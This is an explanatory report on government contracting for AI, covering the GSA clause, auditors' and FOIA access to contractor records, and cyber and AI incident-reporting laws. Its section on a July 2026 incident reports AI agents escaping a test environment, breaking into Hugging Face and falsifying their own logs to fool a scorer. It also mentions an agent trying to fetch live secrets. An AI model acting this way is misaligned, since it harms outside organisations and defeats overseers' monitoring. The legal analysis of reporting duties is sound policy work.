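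Some critics worry that agencies will misuse the power to test. The final clause omits most of the earlier language on "unbiased AI principles", which had required models to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas", but it still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the phrase could mean different things to different people. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time. An official could use both powers to put political pressure on a supplier, which is a good reason to define the tests' purpose.

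### Notice of changes, and the suppliers behind the contractor

The notice rules address the silent updates that troubled the hospital earlier. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main deadlines in the final version:

- 30 days before a planned material change, such as replacing the model
- 5 business days after a model's provider announces that it will withdraw the model
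- 72 hours after the contractor learns of a material violation of the clause
- 72 hours after the discovery of a security incident that affects government data in the model

The contractor must also give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes the model's answers worse. This rule would apply if the developer's update had made the assistant too ready to reassure patients, but only once the contractor identified the problem. A vendor that never tests the model after an update has nothing to report, so the VA's own tests may be the only way to detect such a change.

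The 72-hour limit for security incidents is longer than FedRAMP's, which Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) gives as one hour. The final clause largely avoids double reporting by letting a contractor send its FedRAMP report to the contracting officer at the same time, if it contains substantially the same information.

GSA twice changed its position on which other companies in the supply chain should be bound. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly supplied the AI system. The June version divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own flow-down clause. Industry groups disliked this version too. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for companies that publish their models' weights. BSA, which represents software companies,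 wanted service providers covered only if they build and run custom systems for the government.

Under the final clause, a contractor must pass the requirements on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI system, but only to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Contractors also do not have to pass on the clause's foreign-control rules for fully open models, but a model qualifies only if its maker publishes its code and training data as well as its weights.

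Limiting the flow-down duty to companies that handle government data makes sense for protecting secrets, but it works less well for finding out why a model failed. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a compute provider, which runs it for the VA's vendor without sending any prompts back to the developer. The developer never handles government data, so the duty might not cover it, yet only the developer has the training records and safety tests. The vendor would have to explain the model to the VA without having a right to demand an explanation from the developer.

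The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including the supplier's standard terms of service, which considerably strengthens the VA's position against the vendor. It does not change the vendor's separate contract with a model developer, and the Coalition for Government Procurement warned that contractors cannot compel developers to disclose the internals of their models. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors. They can show this with a subcontractor's signed statement or with FedRAMP, audit or certification documents, which means much of the checking relies on the same reports.

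An agency that ends a contract because of the contractor's failings can recover some of the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the entire clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the data protections and the power to suspend, but asked whether agency staff were ready to apply the clause.

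The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use immediately and withdraw just as easily. Formal rulemaking has yet to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gave 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to GSA's largest family of contracts. It is too early to know whether agencies will use their testing rights, or whether developers will accept the terms contractors must now ask of them.

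### The European Union's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU have a more flexible option, model contract clauses for buying AI. A network of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published them in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. One set covers high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and a lighter set covers other AI systems. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still has to settle matters such as price, liability and intellectual property.

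The high-risk set follows the AI Act's requirements. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and allow for human oversight. It must also cooperate with audits of its compliance and help the buyer explain to an affected person how the system contributed to a particular decision.

An EU hospital that used these clauses could ask how the supplier had identified and reduced the risk of missed emergencies, whereas the VA could mostly ask for existing documents. The EU duty to explain requires more than a summary of recorded steps, although nobody can yet fully explain why a language model produced a particular output. GSA's clause has firmer deadlines for reporting changes and an express right to run secret tests. Its greatest advantage is that it is included in every GSA purchase it covers,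 while the EU clauses are voluntary, so a small hospital still has to persuade the supplier to sign them.

### Agency and contractor compared

Contractors that run systems for a US agency must meet nearly the same security standard as the agency itself, at least on paper. The gap is wider for AI, where the agency must do most of the work of evaluating the model and the contractor mainly has to help.

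| Duty | US federal agency | Its contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the system | Controls from NIST 800-53, chosen by risk | The same catalogue for systems it runs for the agency, through FedRAMP if it sells a cloud service; the shorter 800-171 for its own systems in defence work |
| Undergo independent checks | Yearly evaluation by its inspector general or an outside auditor | For cloud services and some defence work, an assessor it chooses and pays; for much other defence work, self-assessment |
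| Judge whether an AI model is fit for use | Test high-impact AI, assess its effects and monitor it | Provide existing documents and let the government run tests, under the GSA clause |
| Disclose trade secrets about a model | Keep the contractor's confidential documents confidential | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, under GSA's June version |
| Deal with changes to a model | Decide whether to go on using it | Give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, and 7 days' notice after identifying a loss of safety or quality |
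| Answer for suppliers | Remains responsible under FISMA for systems that contractors run | Vet AI subcontractors, and pass duties on to those that handle government data |

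## Can public auditors and citizens see the records a contractor holds?

Public auditors can see some of a contractor's records, but citizens can usually see only those the agency has obtained. If the VA had built and run the triage assistant itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could audit it for Congress, the VA's inspector general could investigate it for waste and misconduct, and anyone could request the VA's records about it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A company that runs the assistant for the VA does not have to answer FOIA requests, and what it must show GAO depends on how the VA bought the service.

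### What auditors can demand from a contractor

Most large negotiated federal contracts give GAO access to records that are "directly pertinent" to the contract. GAO can often interview the contractor's employees about the contract too. But a contractor does not have to create or keep any record it would not keep in the ordinary course of business (Federal Register, *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit*, 2025).

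GAO's access is narrower when an agency buys a commercial service, one that the company also sells on the open market. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 12.5* (2026), GAO then has no right to interview the contractor's employees. The law on contractors' records also does not apply to commercial subcontractors, unless they had to certify their costs or prices. An anti-kickback law, *41 U.S.C. § 8704*, lets GAO and inspectors general search a contractor's premises and books, but not under a commercial contract.

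If the VA bought the assistant as a commercial service, GAO could read the vendor's correspondence with the VA about missed emergencies. It would have no right to interview the engineer who wrote the assistant's instructions, and normally no right to see the developer's or compute provider's files. More purchases are likely to fall under these rules. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to buy commercial products and services wherever practicable, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026).

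Even the phrase "directly pertinent" excludes many of a contractor's records. In 1974 GAO demanded cost records from the drug company Merck, which had sold medicines to the VA and a defence agency at fixed prices. Merck refused, and in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court let GAO see records of the direct costs of making the medicines, such as materials and labour, but not of indirect costs such as research and marketing.

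A developer could argue by analogy that its safety tests are general research on a model it sells to everyone. That argument would be weaker for tests it ran for the VA or cited to win the contract. The case was also about costs, so it does not settle whether GAO can see records of how well a product works.

Inspectors general can avoid some of these limits because the Inspector General Act lets them subpoena documents from private companies, including subcontractors, without relying on a contract clause. The VA's inspector general could therefore demand the developer's test results during an investigation, although the developer could ask a court to narrow the demand.

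In the UK, the National Audit Office can see documents that the audited department holds or controls. A 2003 order extended its access to contractors' documents that relate to a department's accounts, but its access to a contractor's other files depends more on the contract. Australia goes further, and since 2011 its Auditor-General has been able to audit a contractor's own performance in delivering a service for the government. The Auditor-General can also demand documents and answers under oath. An Australian auditor could examine the triage vendor directly, while GAO would look at the vendor's records mainly to judge the VA.

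### What recent audits could not find

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* examined how the Canadian province chose "AI scribes", programs that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had submitted no third-party audit report, SOC report or ISO 27001 certificate. Five had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required. The province's evaluators had also found errors in the notes from most of the approved systems.

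The same auditors learned more about a facial-recognition service because the ministry had requested and kept the vendor's test reports. They could see from the reports, without needing a right to enter the vendor's offices, that the test sample was too small and did not represent Ontario's population.

Other governments lack even basic facts about their suppliers. GAO found US procurement data too imprecise to total 24 agencies' cloud spending, so it left the figures out of its June 2026 report. For *Dark clouds are looming* (2025), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked Dutch ministries to list their cloud services. The ministries listed 1,588 but did not know whether the cloud was public, private or a mixture for 26% of them. They also had not assessed the risks of 84 of their 126 most important public cloud services.

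Agencies do not always share the records they hold. *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (NOTUS, 2026) reports that GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues", including outright refusals. In a review of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, analysts had to work largely from court filings, official notices and press releases. GAO's general counsel said the office still gets what it needs for most of its work, and GAO had also complained of delays under the previous administration. The difference in openness between agencies and contractors is therefore clearer in law than in practice.

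### When a contractor's file becomes a public record

FOIA covers "agency records", and the leading case on the meaning of that term concerned diabetes research. A group of private doctors and scientists had used about $15 million in federal grants to study more than 1,000 patients. They reported that the drug tolbutamide increased the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on their study when it proposed a warning label. An association of doctors who doubted the findings asked for the raw data, and the researchers refused.

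The doctors then requested the data from the federal health department under FOIA. The department refused on 7 August 1975, saying that none of its branches had seen the data, that the data belonged to a private group, and that it had no duty to acquire them. The doctors sued the following month and lost in two lower courts. In March 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against them, by seven votes to two, in *Forsham v. Harris*.

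The Court held that a document becomes an agency record only if an agency creates or obtains it. The department had a contractual and regulatory right to take the data, and the FDA had relied on the published results, but neither fact made the data an agency record. The doctors received the small sample of data that the FDA had copied during its audit. An agency can therefore limit what the public sees by reading a company's test report on the company's screen and taking no copy.

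The decision does not apply to all contractor records, although FOIA Wiki's *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases* describes it as covering contractors as well as grant recipients. In *Burka v. HHS* (1996), a federal appeals court treated survey data held by a contractor as agency records because the agency had ordered the survey and tightly controlled the results. Since 2007, FOIA has also covered records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. The nurse's notes would probably remain VA records on a compute provider's servers, though privacy exemptions would protect them from disclosure. The developer's safety tests would not be VA records unless the VA obtained them.

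Even if the agency has a document, it may withhold it under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that a company does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when the company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

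### A request for the triage assistant's test results

Suppose a journalist asks the VA for every test of the triage assistant. The VA normally has 20 working days to answer. Its FOIA office searches the department's files and sorts the tests by who has them.

| Document | Who has it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the VA doctors' own hundred test cases | VA | Releases the scores, but may withhold staff's draft opinions |
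| Vendor's summary of its tests, sent with its bid | VA and vendor | Withholds the error rates as confidential |
| Vendor's full test log, which the VA could have requested but did not | Vendor | Has no such record |
| Developer's safety tests | Developer | Has no such record |

Before releasing the summary, the VA must notify the vendor and give it a chance to object. The vendor replies that it never publishes its error rates and that the VA promised to keep them private. The VA then sends the journalist a summary with the numbers blacked out. The journalist can appeal within the department and then sue, but a court cannot order the VA to hand over tests it never obtained.

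If the VA decides to release the numbers, the vendor can sue to block the release. Lawyers call this a "reverse" FOIA suit, and the Supreme Court has allowed such suits since 1979, according to the Justice Department's history of the Act.

Somewhat different rules would apply to a British hospital. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information that someone else holds "on behalf of" a public authority. If an NHS hospital had paid the vendor to test the assistant on its patients, the Act would probably cover the results even if they never left the vendor's computers. It probably would not cover results from tests the vendor ran to develop its product, because the vendor would hold those for its own purposes.

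The British exemption for trade secrets and commercial harm is also weaker than Exemption 4. The hospital must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it, so a journalist could argue that patients need to know how often the assistant misses emergencies. A separate exemption for information given in confidence is harder to overcome, which gives vendors a reason to supply their test results on confidential terms.

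### What vendors tell public buyers

Public access depends heavily on what the agency obtains, so what vendors volunteer matters. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. They scored 39 completed forms on their level of disclosure and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

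Vendors described their products' purpose much better than their performance. On training data, 22 of the 39 forms received the lowest score. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

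Some vendors could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Others saw the form as marketing, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. Vendors also feared public records laws. One said that "everything's FOIAed" and that a competitor could read the answers.

The forms were voluntary and mostly written for publication, so they do not show what the same vendors would tell a buyer in confidence. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 about how their cities buy AI.

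Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer basic questions, such as whether they would train models on a city's data or how accurate a product was for different demographic groups. One city bought a gunshot detection system but received no performance results or advice on how to measure performance, so its staff devised their own tests. When another vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", an IT director refused to buy the product. She could refuse because her city required an AI review before any purchase. Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and the purchases went ahead.

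Many purchases also went unreviewed. City staff could use free tools or buy cheap ones with a purchasing card, and some cities reused another government's contract without renegotiating it. In these cases, the city often had no chance to ask for test results, and anyone who later requested records would find little.

The interviews came mostly from larger cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts, and they did not include vendors, so they cannot show how common refusals are across the country. But they are consistent with the FactSheets and suggest that confidentiality alone would not persuade every vendor to share information.

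Some buyers lacked the expertise to use more information. One city's privacy specialist asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know what counted as a good result. Some federal agency officials told GAO that they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

### The case for keeping contractors' records private

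When a company sells the government one product, it does not agree to open its whole business to inspection. Congress took this view in 1951, when it narrowed GAO's access from "pertinent" records to "directly pertinent" ones. The amendment's sponsor wanted to limit "snooping". Under a fixed-price contract, the company also bears the risk of higher costs, so the government has less reason to examine its spending.

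Releasing records to the public also creates a greater risk of copying and misuse than a confidential audit does, because rivals and attackers can read whatever an agency releases. Companies may record fewer problems if they expect the public to read about them. Illinois's AI law exempts audit papers from public records requests.

These are good reasons to withhold some records from the public, but weaker ones for withholding them from an auditor who can keep them confidential. The Merck case shows why companies worry about auditors too. GAO first agreed to keep individual drug companies' data anonymous in a voluntary study. Two senators and their staffs wanted the data published, and GAO then sent the companies its formal demands. Companies would have less to fear if the law fixed in advance what an auditor may publish.

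### Clauses, registers and wider information laws

An agency can make more evidence public by obtaining it. A disclosure clause could require the vendor to deliver its full test results before the purchase and after each major update. GAO could then read them in the agency's files, as Ontario's auditors did with the facial-recognition reports. The clause could also list the results the vendor agrees to publish, such as the share of emergencies missed, so that the vendor could not later call them confidential.

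The GovAI Coalition offers a standard addendum that requires vendors to give governments a way to monitor and audit an AI system's performance. Cities can adopt it in part, but it does not help with purchases made on the vendor's own terms. Buyers must also enforce their requirements. Ontario's tender required risk assessments, but five vendors won approval without them.

Public registers would at least tell citizens which systems to ask about. UK central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, and New York State has begun a similar inventory. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, and that several high-profile programmes were missing. Some agencies may have nothing to report, but the missing programmes show that the inventory is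 incomplete.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation with a vendor, then adding independent audits, trials or system tests. This is sensible because a register filled in by vendors will lack whatever they don't report. An entry for the triage assistant would be more useful if it included the VA doctors' own results.

The most ambitious remedy is to apply freedom of information law to contractors. The UK's Information Commissioner asked Parliament for this in 2019, and ministers can already extend the Freedom of Information Act to companies that provide a public authority's services under contract. The United States has a narrower precedent. After *Forsham*, Congress acted in 1998 to let people use FOIA to get research data from universities, hospitals and other non-profit bodies with federal grants, if the government had used the published findings in making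 a rule or similar decision.

A comparable rule for AI contractors could cover the test results an agency relied on to approve a system. The journalist could then request the vendor's full test log even though the VA had never taken a copy. The vendor could still invoke the trade-secret exemption, so the rule would help most if it also required the vendor to publish its error rates. The rule would also need to cover subcontractors, because the vendor may never have seen the developer's safety tests.

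## When must a provider report a failure, to whom and how fast?

A cloud provider usually has one to three days to tell a government agency about a serious cyber incident. A frontier developer has between one and 15 days to report an AI incident, depending on the law and on whether lives are in danger. A reporting duty can reveal failures that outsiders would not know to ask about in an audit or records request. But it covers only failures that meet its definition of an incident, and people outside the company may never hear about the rest.

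| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber incidents and outages** | | | | | |
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud and data-centre operators, among others | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable harm to others, actual or possible | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | In force |
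| DORA (EU) | The financial firm | A "major" technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; update in 72 hours, then a final report within a month | The firm's supervisor | In force |
| CIRCIA (US) | Companies in 16 critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Final rule awaiting publication |
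| Defence contract clause (US) | Defence contractors and subcontractors | A cyber incident affecting protected defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours | Defense Department | In force |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others | A significant incident, even if service continues | 24 hours, then a full report in 72 | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre, then affected customers | Before Parliament |
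| **AI incidents** | | | | | |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from January 2027 |
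| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in the urgent case, a suitable authority | Phased in, with some duties starting in 2027 and others in 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
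| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Depends on the high-risk rules |

### Intrusions and outages

NIS2 covers incidents that have caused or could cause serious harm. Under the European Commission's thresholds for cloud services, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant. So does reduced availability for more than an hour if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

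DORA makes the bank responsible for reporting. If a cloud provider that serves 200 banks fails, it may send one notice under NIS2 while the banks send 200 under DORA, all describing the same fault. Each bank has to get the facts from the provider.

Most of the DORA reports seem to concern breakdowns. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that relatively few of them concern cybersecurity incidents, which the European Supervisory Authorities take as a sign that safeguards and detection are working. That may be right, but the low number could also reflect intrusions that firms haven't noticed.

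The United States has no general reporting rule in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

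The final rule may differ from the 2024 proposal, which CISA estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). CISA held town halls on the proposal in June 2026. These may indicate how it will settle the main disputes, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

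Until then, American duties come from contracts and from rules for particular kinds of company. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes two rules that will continue alongside CIRCIA. One is the 72-hour rule for defence contractors. The other gives companies listed on a stock exchange four business days to report an incident, counted from when they decide it is material to investors.

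In the UK, regulations from 2018 give cloud providers 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Information Commissioner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add the 24-hour notice and extend the rules to more companies. The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it in June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Many of its reforms will also need secondary legislation before they apply (Travers Smith, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

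The Bill would also require a provider, after sending its full report, to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them about it and keep them informed. NIS2 has a looser version of this duty, which applies "where appropriate". An American hospital may wait much longer, because HIPAA gives a cloud provider up to 60 days to tell it about a breach of unsecured patient data, though the provider must not delay unreasonably.

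### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state AI laws, and Illinois's bill adopts its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
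2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

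The states differ mainly in how fast a developer must report. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The Illinois report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later.

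The public will see little of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, according to the California Legislature, and Illinois does the same. From 2029, the Illinois agency must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

The EU's AI Act requires far less damage for a "serious incident". The term covers a single death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

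Article 55 applies this definition to the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies it to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would postpone most of them to as late as December 2027. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

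The diabetes patient's case would meet none of the American definitions, because the triage assistant was working under its vendor's control and harmed only one person. It would not be a cyber incident either, since the service stayed available and nobody broke in. In the EU, the vendor would probably have to report it under the medical device rules, which allow 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. The AI Act leaves most incidents involving medical devices to those rules. In the United States, the duty to report would depend largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration regulated the assistant as a device.

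### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on an unreleased research prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. OpenAI said it had not intended this.

Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

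Goyal and colleagues state that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. They describe the law's definition of a critical safety incident as limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Their summary is right for three of the four kinds of incident, but the fourth is more open than it suggests.

Theft or misuse of model weights and loss of control of a model each count as a reportable failure only if someone is hurt. "Loss of control" describes these events well, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

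Harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct fits the definition of such a risk, since they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also sets a scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and nothing suggests the harm was that large. The more natural reading is that it must be, because the scale is part of the definition, though a lawyer could argue that the law covers any harm, however small, from a risk that might have been catastrophic.

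The rule on deception is where OpenAI might have had to report. It has three parts.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, told Fortune that the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. The agents did this mainly to fool the automated scorer that marked the test. Falsifying logs plausibly subverts monitoring whatever the motive, because developers also rely on logs to see what their agents did, though OpenAI could answer that a scorer is not a safety control.

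Second, the deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception for such evaluations probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the agents could hack, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was testing whether they would falsify records to deceive OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues shorten the condition to behaviour outside an evaluation, which would exclude the whole incident, but the actual wording excludes only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

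Third, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", though the law does not say how much evidence is enough. When hundreds of agents attack another company and hide their tracks, and their developer fails to notice for a week, that is fairly good evidence that a worse incident is possible. OpenAI could point out that the agents did nothing close to catastrophic damage and lacked the safeguards it uses in its public products, but the law covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

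So Goyal and colleagues may be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the statute does not settle it. The developer is the first to judge whether it must report, and if it decides not to, it does not have to explain its decision to anyone. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so a victim or a researcher could have filed one.

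If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July to report, so its deadline was 4 August. Its public statement came two weeks before that. The Illinois rule would have required a report by 23 July. Neither deadline would have shortened the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, because both periods start only when the developer knows of the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore has more time after an incident to report it.

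### Duties outside the state AI laws

OpenAI had a stronger reason to report in Europe because it has signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. The code sets a deadline of five days after the company learns of its model's involvement, which would have been 25 July. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits only loosely. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, though a leak of personal data might count as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

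OpenAI could object that the Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. This objection is weakened by the code, under which signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Even so, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so missing a deadline in July would have had few consequences.

The cyber rules fall mainly on the company whose systems or services the incident compromised, in this case Hugging Face. OpenAI has admitted that its models reached Hugging Face's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If the models reached the personal data of people in the EU, the GDPR gave Hugging Face 72 hours to tell a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. NIS2 might also have required a warning within 24 hours,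 if Hugging Face counts as a large enough cloud provider and the relevant member state had put the directive into national law.

In the United States, Hugging Face did not have to report the breach under CIRCIA because the rule was not in force. If it had been, a breach of this kind could have qualified as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and Hugging Face would have had to report it unless the company was small enough to be exempt. The defence rule would have applied only if Hugging Face held protected defence information.

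The victim, Hugging Face, may therefore have had more reporting duties than OpenAI, the developer whose agents attacked it. This is odd because Hugging Face could describe the damage, but only OpenAI could explain why the agents behaved as they did. Proposed AI incident reporting in Britain could have the same problem. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that it might cover only "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

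The UK government later tabled an amendment to its Bill on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with further legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Its scope is still vague. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller in *Cyber security*.

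### Narrow or broad triggers

The argument for a narrow trigger is that agencies can act on only a limited number of reports. Companies told CISA that its proposed definition would flood it with reports of low-impact incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DORA figures for 2025 give this concern some support, since most incidents classed as "major" caused little or no disruption.

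Reports can also do harm. A description of how an intruder got in can help other intruders, and CISA's critics objected that it would be collecting sensitive information from companies that were themselves victims. Writing a report also takes time from people who are trying to stop the attack.

The case for a broad trigger is that it gives earlier warning. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, describes one that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before HelmGuard's defences stopped it. Nothing was lost, so under the UK Bill HelmGuard could report the attempt but would not have to. Miller argues that such near misses are the early warning when companies use AI agents.

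The British government received just over 300 voluntary reports of ransomware in the past year and believes that significant cases go unreported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The government now plans to make reporting compulsory for medium and large businesses.

Too many reports would be much less of a problem for frontier AI than for general cybersecurity. CIRCIA could cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, while only a few companies train models above the threshold in the state laws. Illinois requires little more than a paragraph per report and keeps it confidential. A state agency could probably read a report on every near miss that these companies thought worth recording.

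Whoever receives the reports could not read about every odd thing AI agents do, because a large developer runs enormous numbers of them and many will occasionally break a rule. A workable trigger would have to cover only the events that matter. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is a reasonable candidate, because it is fairly easy to recognise and is serious even if nobody is hurt. This trigger would have covered the July incident without any argument about catastrophic risk.

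A broader trigger might also change what a developer looks for. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response, and the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. A company that must report near misses has more reason to follow up such signals, but it also has a reason to avoid looking for them, which is one argument for combining a duty to report with a duty to monitor.

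### One incident, several reports

Suppose an intruder breaks into a listed American cloud company that serves banks and hospitals in the EU and holds protected defence information. The company may have to send a NIS2 warning within 24 hours, notify the Defense Department within 72 hours, and make a stock market filing within four business days of deciding that the breach is material. If the intruder reached a government system, FedRAMP's one-hour limit applies too. The company must also tell European hospitals about any breach of patient data without undue delay, because the hospitals have their own 72-hour deadline under the GDPR.

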